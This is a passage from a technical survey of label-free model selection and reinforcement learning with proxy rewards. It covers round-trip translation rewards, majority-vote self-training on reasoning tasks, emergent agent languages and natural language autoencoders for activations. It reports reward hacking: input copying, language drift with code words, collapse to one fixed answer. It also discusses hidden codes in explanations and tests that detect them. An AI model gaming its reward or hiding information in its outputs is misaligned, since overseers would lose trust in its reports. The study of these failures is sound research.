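*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap beyond ordinary image collections. It compared five label-free scores on 51 domain shifts in images, text, biomedical signals and tables, and selecting models with these scores worked clearly less well than selecting with target labels. One of the scores is computed by training a model to label the target data, using those labels to train a second model for the source data, and checking the second model's predictions against the true source labels.

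Some newer methods compare candidate models with each other. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) chooses settings and epochs using both InfoMax and each model's agreement with the average prediction of all candidates.

In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) combined existing validators with a measure of agreement between models. Their tasks were to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and pneumonia in chest X-rays from a new dataset. Each task had nine adaptation methods, with 150 checkpoints per method. They used each of thirteen validators to select one checkpoint from every method, and averaged the predictions of the selected models. They then chose the single checkpoint that agreed most with this average, weighting both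 classes equally.

| How the model was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| InfoMax | 79.8% |
| Loss on labelled source data | 80.7% |
| Best single validator | 81.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
| Agreement with the average of nominated checkpoints | 84.5% |
| Target labels | 90.8% |

Averaging all the checkpoints, without any nominations, produced half of the three-point gain over the best single validator. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that validators need separate nominations from each method because a validator choosing from one common pool may favour methods whose training objective resembles its own score. InfoMax and BNM, for example, are both validators and training objectives.

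Agreement helps when different models make different mistakes, because averaging cancels many of them. It can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. The same problem arises when developers reward a language model for agreeing with itself. The best available checkpoint was still 6.3 points more accurate than the chosen one, a large difference for a medical test.

A small labelled sample would help, but it may identify only the worst models, as with the hundred parallel sentences in translation. Saito and colleagues found that accuracy on a few labelled target examples per class varied too much to be reliable for choosing between checkpoints. Even with 100 labelled scans, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

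## Language models rewarded for round trips or for agreeing with themselves

In most of the cases so far, developers trained a model on one objective and used a proxy metric to choose a checkpoint. With reinforcement learning, they can train on the proxy itself. The model generates several outputs, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the next update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Two kinds of reward can be computed without correct answers. One measures how closely a text matches the original after a round trip, and the other measures how often a model's answers agree with each other.

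### Selecting on a score and training on it

Suppose a translation model copies its input once in every 10,000 outputs. Choosing the best of 40 checkpoints by round-trip score does harm only if one of the 40 already copies a lot, and ordinary training may never produce such a checkpoint. Reinforcement learning needs only an occasional copy, because each one earns a high reward and makes further copies more likely. In this invented example, every round of training doubles the odds of copying:

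| Rounds of training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are copies | 0.01% | 0.3% | 9% | 62% | 99% |

Training runs sample enough answers for such rare outputs to appear. One run described below samples 512 answers per step, so a one-in-10,000 output would appear about 20 times in 400 steps.

The correlation of 0.95 between round-trip score and translation quality came from checkpoints that were not trained to raise the round-trip score, so it may not hold for models that were.

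### Dual learning rewards reconstruction and fluency

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained an English-French and a French-English model together. If the first model translates an English sentence x as y, the reward is

r = α × log P(y) + (1 − α) × log P(x | y).

P(y) is the probability of y under a fixed French language model, and P(x | y) is the probability that the return model recovers the original sentence x from y. The program scores the two most likely translations of each sentence and adjusts the outward model according to their rewards. The return model learns to produce x from y, as in back-translation. The program repeats the procedure starting from French sentences.

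Both models started from ordinary training on parallel data, either 12 million sentence pairs or a tenth of them. The table gives BLEU scores before and after dual learning.

| System | English to French | French to English | Round trip from English | Round trip from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million pairs | 25.32 | 22.27 | 28.28 | 32.63 |
| The same, after dual learning | 28.73 | 27.50 | 48.94 | 50.38 |
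| 12 million pairs | 29.92 | 27.49 | 39.92 | 45.05 |
| The same, after dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 51.84 | 54.65 |

Dual learning improved every translation score, but it raised the round-trip scores far more. In the small system, the round trip from English gained 20.7 points, while translation into French gained 3.4. The round-trip score also became a poor basis for comparing systems, as the second and third rows show. The small system with dual learning scored 9 points higher than the ordinary large system on the round trip from English, but it scored 1.2 points lower on translation into French and the same on translation into English.

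Some of the extra round-trip gain may come from more literal wording. For example, the model translated "the majority of the growth" into good French both before and after dual learning. Before, it wrote "la plus grande partie de la croissance", which came back into English as "most of the growth". Afterwards, it wrote "la majorité de la croissance", which came back with "majority" preserved.

The fluency term alone was too weak to prevent copying. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, so 199 units of log fluency count as much as one unit of log reconstruction probability. If copying a 20-word English sentence lowered its log fluency as French by 5 units per word, or 100 in total, it would subtract only 0.5 from the reward. Copying would still increase the total reward if it made the model more than 1.65 times as likely to reconstruct the original sentence.

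Several other choices probably kept the models translating. They could already translate at the start, and real sentence pairs initially made up half of each batch, a share that fell gradually to zero. The outward model's learning rate was a hundredth of the return model's, so the reward changed the outward translations slowly. Xia and colleagues trained for a fixed period of one week and chose their settings by cross-validation.

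*Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) used the same kind of reward within a single multilingual model, and *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) combined dual learning with training on parallel data. *Dual Learning* (2020), a theoretical study, describes an undesired case that the method does not detect.

### English that drifts when only the German counts

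*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured how an intermediate text changes when the reward depends only on the final text. One model translated French image captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. Both models had already been trained to translate on transcribed talks, so the intermediate text started out as English. The researchers had English reference captions but used them only for measurement.

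| Further training | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-German model | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, with a reward for matching the image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| The same, with a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| The same, with both extra rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training both models raised the German score by 8.2 points. Training only the second model, which left the English unchanged, gave 6.1 of those points because that model adapted to captions. Training the first model as well added the other 2.1 points but lowered the English score by 14.8.

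The drifted English was often repetitive. One caption about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", but the second model still produced a German sentence about an older man. The first model tended to keep the words needed to produce the German. It reproduced 38% of the nouns in a set of English references, close to the 43% for the model with both extra rewards. It reproduced only 22% of the occurrences of "to", compared with 62% for that model.

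One trained pair of models also developed a code word, using "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words. Training alone produced this swap of word meanings, which is one of the invertible codes described earlier.

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds the log probability of the English under a language model to the reward. This restored most of the grammar, but the translation model began adding quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text and rare in captions. The second rewards English that fits the photograph, as scored by a model trained to match captions with pictures. The photograph gives evidence about meaning that the translation models do not control. For example, "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent but doesn't match a photograph of a child. They found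 no such swaps when they used both remedies.

Fluent English also improved the German, so the language the first model drifted into during reinforcement learning was no more useful for the task than English.

The stopping rule couldn't detect any of this, because Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to the BLEU score for the German captions, which improved while the English got worse.

### Round-trip rewards for languages with little data

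Attia and Fikri applied a round-trip reward to NLLB-200, a model that already translates about 200 languages. They used versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and 6,000 English sentences whose translations they discarded. For each sentence, the model samples four translations and translates each one back four times. The reward is the returned English's score on chrF++, a version of chrF.

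The table gives the smaller model's chrF++ scores against reference translations. Back-translation had an advantage because it used real text in the target language, while the round-trip method needed only English.

| English into | Before training | Back-translation | Round-trip reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.34 | 28.13 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.57 | 23.96 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 20.13 | 22.50 |
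| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.38 | 47.61 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 53.31 | 52.79 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 45.36 | 43.97 |

The average gain over the untrained model is 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. The paper's own averages imply smaller gains, but its averages for the untrained models don't match the scores for the six languages.

The reward doesn't discourage copying. Scores against reference translations improved, so copying didn't take over, probably because NLLB-200 starts out as a competent translator, a marker specifies the output language, and training penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. However, the settings list an update of the reference copy every 16 steps. If this means that a recent version of the model replaces the copy, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far.

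The most important protection may be that the reward seems to apply only to the translation back into the original language. According to the paper, "the model is trained on the back-translation phase". If so, the outward translations change only indirectly, as in ordinary back-translation. Attia and Fikri also list monitoring for copying among their precautions, but they don't report a copying ratio.

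The fluency of the translations, which they checked separately, improved in five languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Across several languages, chrF++ gave an average gain of 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for BLEU. When Attia and Fikri used BLEURT, a neural score of similarity in meaning, the reward rose quickly while the quality of the translations into Central Aymara collapsed. Moon and colleagues had found that round trips ranked finished systems much better when scored with a neural similarity measure, but those systems had not been trained to increase that score.

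Attia and Fikri had no label-free stopping rule. They trained for two epochs, or about 8,000 steps, and tracked progress on validation sentences with reference translations. In the BLEURT run, a patience rule based on the reward would have continued training through the collapse.

### Majority votes as a reward

A round trip works only if the input can be recovered from the output. The answer to a mathematics question may be a single number, which isn't enough to reconstruct the question. Developers can instead ask the model the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Each response that gives that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.

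Suppose the correct answer is 12. The table shows four possible sets of eight sampled answers. The last column counts the answers that get the same reward as they would if they were scored against the correct answer.

| Sampled answers | Majority | Average reward | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 | 12 | 0.63 | 8 of 8 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12, 9 | 15 | 0.50 | 1 of 8 |
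| 15, 15, 9, 20, 18, 7, 30, 4 | 15 | 0.25 | 6 of 8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 of 8 |

In the second row, training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. In the third, the majority answer is also wrong, but most of the rewards are right because most of the answers are wrong in different ways.

The last row shows the degenerate solution, a model that answers "1" to every question. It always agrees with itself, so its average reward is 1, the highest possible value. This solution is also stable. The update depends on the difference between each reward and the average for that question, and when all eight rewards are 1, every difference is 0. The reward therefore doesn't move the model away from this solution, just as the back-translation objective doesn't move a model away from copying.

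### Large gains on small sets of questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *TTRL* to train models directly on the unlabelled questions of a test. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
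| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On AIME, only 37% of the initial majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and explain that the wrong answers were widely scattered, so most of them did not match the wrong majority (as in the third row of the previous table). The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because only 12.9% of answers were right, so a program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing.

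The gains were smaller on harder problems. For a smaller model, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 points on the hardest. The accuracy of another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to 0 on AIME. Zuo and colleagues fixed the amount of training in advance, at 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME.

### The same answer to every question

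Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model by majority vote on larger collections and tested it on other questions. On two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent words and the answer "1".

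The reward jumped at the same time as accuracy collapsed. A patience rule based on the reward would therefore have selected the useless model.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a stranger version of the same failure. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a three-billion-parameter model still worked out that one solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and that a wheel's maximum speed was τ₀/k, but gave 0 as the final answer to both questions. Because the reward compares only final answers, the model kept some of its ability to solve the problems but stopped using it to answer.

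Collapse depends strongly on the number of training questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on samples of different sizes. Runs with 32 or 128 questions remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. With few questions, the model can settle on a separate answer to each one, after which the reward differences disappear and training has little further effect. With many questions, training keeps reaching ones on which the model's answers still disagree, and giving the same answer to every question becomes an easy way to raise the reward. This helps explain the good results that Zuo and colleagues reported when training on at most 500 questions at a time.

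### Confidence rewards

Other methods reward a model for being confident in what it writes, without a vote. He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each. All five first improved accuracy and later reduced it, but in different ways:

| Reward | Easy way to raise it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Write less | Answers became too short |
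| Average log probability or low entropy per word | Repeat predictable words | Answers became repetitive |
| Difference from a uniform guess at each word | Be more certain of each word | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Agree on a final answer | Accuracy declined slowly |

Longer answers usually have a lower total probability, but averaging over length rewards padding, as Artetxe and colleagues found when they tuned a translation system with a language model.

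Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the most stable majority-vote settings He and colleagues found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

### Looking for a warning that needs no labels

Since a rising reward can mean either progress or collapse, developers need another signal. Shafayat and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how far the next-word probabilities have moved. It rose sharply when training collapsed. They didn't test it as a stopping rule, but a developer who saved checkpoints regularly could go back to one from before the jump.

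A fixed limit on the reward would work less well. When the researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly reached about 0.9 and stayed there, but the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. Its divergence from the original model remained much lower than in the run that collapsed, so divergence separated the two cases better than the reward did.

Entropy is hard to interpret because it can stay high or fall when a run fails. It stayed high throughout two unsuccessful runs by Zuo and colleagues. The rewards for confidence drove it down as the answers became repetitive. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced almost random words along with a completely predictable answer, so its average entropy per word would hide how predictable the answer was.

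He and colleagues propose the "Model Collapse Step", the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with correct answers, so the measure may help developers choose which model to train. It requires labels, although the paper says it doesn't, because its definition compares the majority-vote rewards with those from the correct answers. A run that has fallen to 1% is also long past the point where a developer would have wanted to stop it.

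A simpler check would be to count how many different questions receive the same final answer. This would detect the models that answered "1" or "0" to everything, for the same reason that the InfoMax score gives a low score to a classifier that labels every animal a cat. It wouldn't detect a model that was consistently wrong but gave a different answer to each question.

A few labels make it much easier to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with correct answers. The checkpoint that did best on these problems was also close to the best on all the other tests. The peak was high and the collapse severe, so even a small sample was enough to locate the turning point.

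### Making collapse less rewarding

Another approach is to take the majority vote once, with the original model, and use those answers as fixed training labels. Shafayat and colleagues found this much more stable and about as accurate. Answering "1" to everything then earns a reward only on questions where the original majority was 1. But the labels can't improve as the model does, and any wrong ones remain.

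Voting across rephrased versions of a question is a weaker safeguard against collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance declined sharply on three models under ordinary majority-vote training, but remained stable under its version with rephrased questions. Rephrasing may make collapse less likely, but a model that always answers "1" still gives the same answer to every rephrasing and gets the maximum reward.

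*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when it meets a strict standard of agreement, which avoids training on weak majorities such as two votes out of eight. It also uses unlikely answers as negative examples. A model that always gives the same fixed answer would still meet the agreement standard, because its votes are unanimous.

### Sharpening, and the case that training does more

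He and colleagues argue that all these rewards mainly sharpen what a model already believes. Let p be the probability of the majority answer to a question. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward while limiting divergence from the current model, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where a smaller β allows a larger change. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), whether or not it is correct. If this factor is 2 and the answer starts with a probability of 40%, five rounds raise it to 96%.

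Their theorem concludes that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer never changes and its probability rises in every round. These assumptions are not quite enough as stated, because a probability can keep rising in ever smaller steps and level off below 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result, that the most likely answer eventually takes all the probability. Experiments support the general picture. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 questions, one at a time, only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22 questions, training strengthened the answer the model already preferred.

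But sharpening each question separately can't explain all the gains. If training did only that, the model's accuracy could not exceed that of its original majority votes. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy did exceed this limit, by more than 20 points for one model on AMC. In another study, He and colleagues trained on six questions where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two other questions still changed from wrong to right.

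Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the gradients from many questions, and a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. The gradients from wrong majorities point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, which leaves the direction that the correct ones share. On five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error, once they corrected for the random choice of questions. For one model's first batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

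They then tested which reward errors do damage. Reversing up to 30% of correct rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share with a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones changed it. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

This also fits the collapse. Answering "1" to every question is an error common to all questions, so once it starts to spread, larger batches would reinforce it instead of averaging it out. Wilson and colleagues measured the directions of errors only up to step 20 of a run, which is too early to show when that might begin.

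Their comparison also leaves out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because correct labels then give no gradient. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main model's first batch. When the answers are all wrong but differ from each other, majority voting still picks one and trains the model towards it, so the actual majority-vote update contains errors left out of the comparison. Training with correct answers also finished ahead in their own experiments.

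Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem of wrong majorities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sample may miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. Extra samples remove the first kind of error, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, they make the majority more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 40% of the time. A single sample is then wrong 60% of the time, a majority of nine samples 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

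Wang and colleagues therefore address only the first kind. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the votes are divided, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. They argue that the second kind generally can't be identified without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a correct one.

For some tasks, a program can easily provide that information by running code against tests or checking whether an arithmetic expression reaches its target, without anyone supplying a solution. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds this kind of check to the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose to one that a tool has verified. The method needs a tool that can check the answer, and many questions outside mathematics and programming have no such tool.

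## Translating agent messages and model activations that no person can read

For most of the tasks so far, labels were missing only because nobody had paid an expert to supply them. A bilingual reader can check a translation, and a laboratory can check a virtual stain. But no expert can read the codes that programs can develop as they learn to cooperate, or the thousands of numbers that make up a language model's internal state partway through a sentence. Researchers have turned both into English with methods close to unsupervised translation.

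### A model fluent in English and Klingon

Suppose a language model trains on a lot of text in English and in Klingon, which stands here for any alien language. No translations between the two exist, and nobody speaks both. The model learns to predict the next word well in each language, and in doing so probably learns enough to translate between them, at least roughly. The difficulty is finding a training objective that makes it translate as well as it can.

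A prompt alone doesn't get a model to give its own best guess at a translation. If the prompt describes researchers who have studied a Klingon phrase and are about to state its meaning, the model will continue with what human researchers would probably have written, which may be worse than its own guess.

Developers often improve language models with human feedback, in which people compare two outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But a rater who doesn't know Klingon can judge only whether the English translation is fluent and plausible. If one output translates a word as "great success" and the other as "minor success", the rater has no basis for choosing.

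In debate, another training method, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. It works best when the judge can settle a dispute by answering smaller questions within it. A dispute about a word's meaning doesn't break down this way, because the evidence is a slight tendency across thousands of sentences, and to interpret any one of them the debaters must first agree on what its other words mean. The models also may not be able to cite the evidence, as a Spanish speaker can't list all the conversations that taught them a word.

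Back-translation could probably get such a fluent model started, but any consistent swap of meanings would still pass a round trip. Round-trip scoring also discourages honest vagueness. The best available translation of a rare word may be "a small animal, perhaps like a frog", which doesn't contain enough information to recover the Klingon word. A confident wrong name that always stands for the same animal would score higher.

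One proposal is to score the model's explanations by how much they help a person predict Klingon text. The person reads the beginning of a passage along with the model's notes and guesses the next word, and the rest of the passage shows whether the guess is right. The model could get a high score by putting the next word in its notes. Developers could prevent that by making the model write a whole dictionary before it knows which passage the person will read.

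A false dictionary would then lower the score, which it doesn't do in a round trip. If the dictionary swaps "four" and "eight", a person who reads the Klingon for "two and two make" will choose the word for eight and be wrong. The person's knowledge of the world connects the two languages, much as photographs did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with drifting English. The connection is weakest for subjects people know nothing about, where a translation would be most valuable.

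### Messages between trained agents

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate a language that has no bilingual speakers. They trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one network, the Sender, sees a photograph and sends a message of six symbols from a set of 64. The other, the Receiver, uses the message to pick out that photograph from ten. Training rewards only correct choices, so nothing encourages the messages to resemble a human language.

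Deciding when to stop training the players is easy, because the program records which photograph the Sender saw. Levy and colleagues used ordinary early stopping on validation loss. The translator is harder to judge, because a correct choice by the Receiver doesn't reveal what the message means in English.

They treated the messages as text in one language and English photograph captions as text in the other. They then took a language model already trained on English, trained it further on the messages, and finally trained it with denoising and back-translation. To see how the game shapes the language, they varied the nine wrong photographs. For a photograph of a giraffe, these could show other giraffes (the category game), other animals (supercategory), nine different kinds of object (inter-category) or anything (random).

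The photographs came from MSCOCO, which has five captions per photograph. The researchers compared each translation with all five captions and kept the highest score. They also used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

| Game | Correct choices from ten photographs | BLEU of the translations | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
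| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained players | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The translations recover some information from the players' messages, since translating messages from untrained players recovered almost none. The same method scored only 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, although the output was fluent. There were relatively few Chinese captions to learn from, so the low score doesn't show that the players' code is easier to translate than Chinese.

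BLEU also understates quality here, since even human MSCOCO captions got only 19.0 in Mao and Lee's test, which used slightly different scoring. The translations look worse on CLIP, where real captions score 0.29 and the translations close only 18% to 29% of the gap between the untrained players and human writers. The translations tend to name the main object and then add things that aren't there, such as "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues think the translator learned to expect captions of a certain length and fills the remaining space.

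The researchers trained the translator without parallel data but needed such data to evaluate it. Each message describes a photograph, and each photograph has captions, so a message and its captions form a rough translation pair. The researchers used these pairs as labels only after training. Someone translating whale calls, or messages between programs that don't describe captioned photographs, would have no such pairs.

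Evidence from one pair of players may not apply to another. When the researchers trained several pairs on the same game and translated their messages about the same photographs, the scores of individual translations were uncorrelated between pairs. Each pair had evidently developed its own language, so a developer can't assume a setting or stopping point that suits one pair will suit another.

One proposal for future work is to translate a message into English and back, then have the Receiver judge how well the result preserves the original. This would be better than comparing the symbols directly, which counts harmless differences as errors when two different messages lead the Receiver to the same photograph. But the Receiver never reads the English, so a translator that consistently swapped "zebra" and "giraffe" would still pass.

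A small change would close that gap: a person, or a model such as CLIP, could read the English and choose from the same ten photographs. A translator that confused zebras with giraffes would then do badly. The test would still need the photographs but no captions, although CLIP itself learned from captioned images.

### A round trip from numbers to words

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know what information an activation contains, but nobody can read one.

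In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate activations into English. The work comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate of h. The loss is the average squared error,

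L = average of |h − AR(z)|²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always answered h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average answer leaves an error of 0.5 and the NLA leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

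This is a round-trip score for activations. Unlike the translation systems, an NLA starts the round trip only from activations, never from an English description, so no part of its loss compares the explanations with real English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

When they started both parts as plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, since it had never received an activation as input. They therefore began with supervised training, for which they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3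 to 0.4. The summaries serve as makeshift labels, but they are guesses, because Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activation.

The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of activations, mostly from ordinary text.
2. The verbalizer writes explanations for each one.
3. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each explanation, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for a smaller error.
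4. The program updates the verbalizer by reinforcement learning and the reconstructor by ordinary training on the true activations.

A KL divergence penalty limits how far the verbalizer's wording can drift. But the verbalizer still trains directly on the proxy, as in the previous section, so training favors explanations that only the reconstructor can decode more strongly than it does in a back-translation system.

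### More informative, no more truthful

Nobody knows everything an activation contains, but researchers can sometimes arrange for it to contain a particular fact. The text might imply the user's occupation, for example, and a program can check whether the explanation mentions it. On five evaluations of this kind, with NLAs for three Claude models, scores improved as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA.

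FVE was less useful for comparing different NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best results on four of the five evaluations. The underlying models also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with translation, where round-trip scores ranked checkpoints from one run better than they ranked different systems.

Other measures did not improve with FVE. The writing got steadily worse during training, and the explanations' rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details.

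The best checkpoint therefore depends on the purpose. A developer who wants as much information as possible would train for longer, and one who wants clear prose would stop earlier. Neither can use the rate of false claims to choose between checkpoints.

FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount, and the curve has no peak or natural end to show when to stop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they chose each training budget "pragmatically" and describe no rule for stopping. Computing time was presumably one consideration. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

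More training didn't always help with related tasks, either. The researchers took verbalizers from four points in a run and trained them further to answer questions about activations. The one from the warm start sometimes did better than those with more reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to reconstruct an activation without explaining it

The verbalizer could earn a high reward by quoting the text the model was reading. The reconstructor consists of the model's own early layers plus a simple learned adjustment, so an exact quotation would let it repeat much of the computation that produced the activation. This is the NLA's version of input copying. The quotation would be true but useless to someone who already has the text.

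The explanations in these runs could not quote a whole text, because the activations came from texts longer than the explanations' length limit. They sometimes quoted whole sentences, but the researchers found that quotation did not dominate. Developers could monitor quotation with the copying ratio from machine translation.

The second way is a private code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits, far more than readable English of that length carries. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising, so a patience rule based on FVE would have kept the garbled version.

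A code could also be hidden in normal English, as CycleGAN's was in normal-looking maps. If an explanation has 100 places where two wordings are equally natural, the choices between them can carry 100 bits that no reader would notice. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the wording of explanations, gave the new versions to the reconstructor and measured how far FVE fell. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the points caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. This is good evidence that little of the information depended on exact wording.

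Two other changes did lower FVE considerably, and the drop may have grown late in training. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, which removes information whichever hypothesis is right. The other removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent. The researchers consider both drops unsurprising, but the second is harder to dismiss because it means the reconstructor was getting useful information from statements that a careful reader would reject.

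The third way is plausible invention. Suppose the verbalizer describes every legal document as a letter from a lawyer in Boston. The description is usually false, but the reconstructor can learn that it means "legal document". A paraphrase or French translation would keep both the lawyer and Boston. The table gives the expected results for each kind of explanation.

| What the explanation contains | FVE | FVE after a paraphrase | Claims checked against the text |
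|---|---|---|---|
| A true description | High | High | True |
| A quotation from the text | High | Somewhat lower | True but redundant |
| A code in odd wording | High | Much lower | Meaningless |
| False claims used consistently | High | High | False |

Checking claims against the text is the only one of these tests that exposes consistent false claims. It needs no human labels, because another language model can do the checking. But it can't test claims about anything other than the text, such as a claim that the model suspects a trick.

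The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Removing a true claim generally lowered FVE more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the subject lowered it more than removing an unrelated one, so the related false claims carried information. Both results were noisy, so FVE is only a weak test of an individual claim.

Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers treat repetition as a sign of reliability. Relying on repetition has the same weakness as a majority vote, because a consistent error would also be repeated.

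These tests could provide a better stopping score than plain FVE. Suppose paraphrasing lowers one checkpoint's FVE from 0.70 to 0.66 and a later checkpoint's from 0.78 to 0.50. A developer would choose the later checkpoint by plain FVE but the earlier one by FVE after paraphrasing, because the earlier one depends less on exact wording. The developer could also reject any checkpoint whose share of true claims falls below a set minimum.

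### Starting from false explanations

The warm start may influence the final explanations more than the FVE suggests. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using Anthropic's published code and changing only the summaries the NLA learned from during the warm start.

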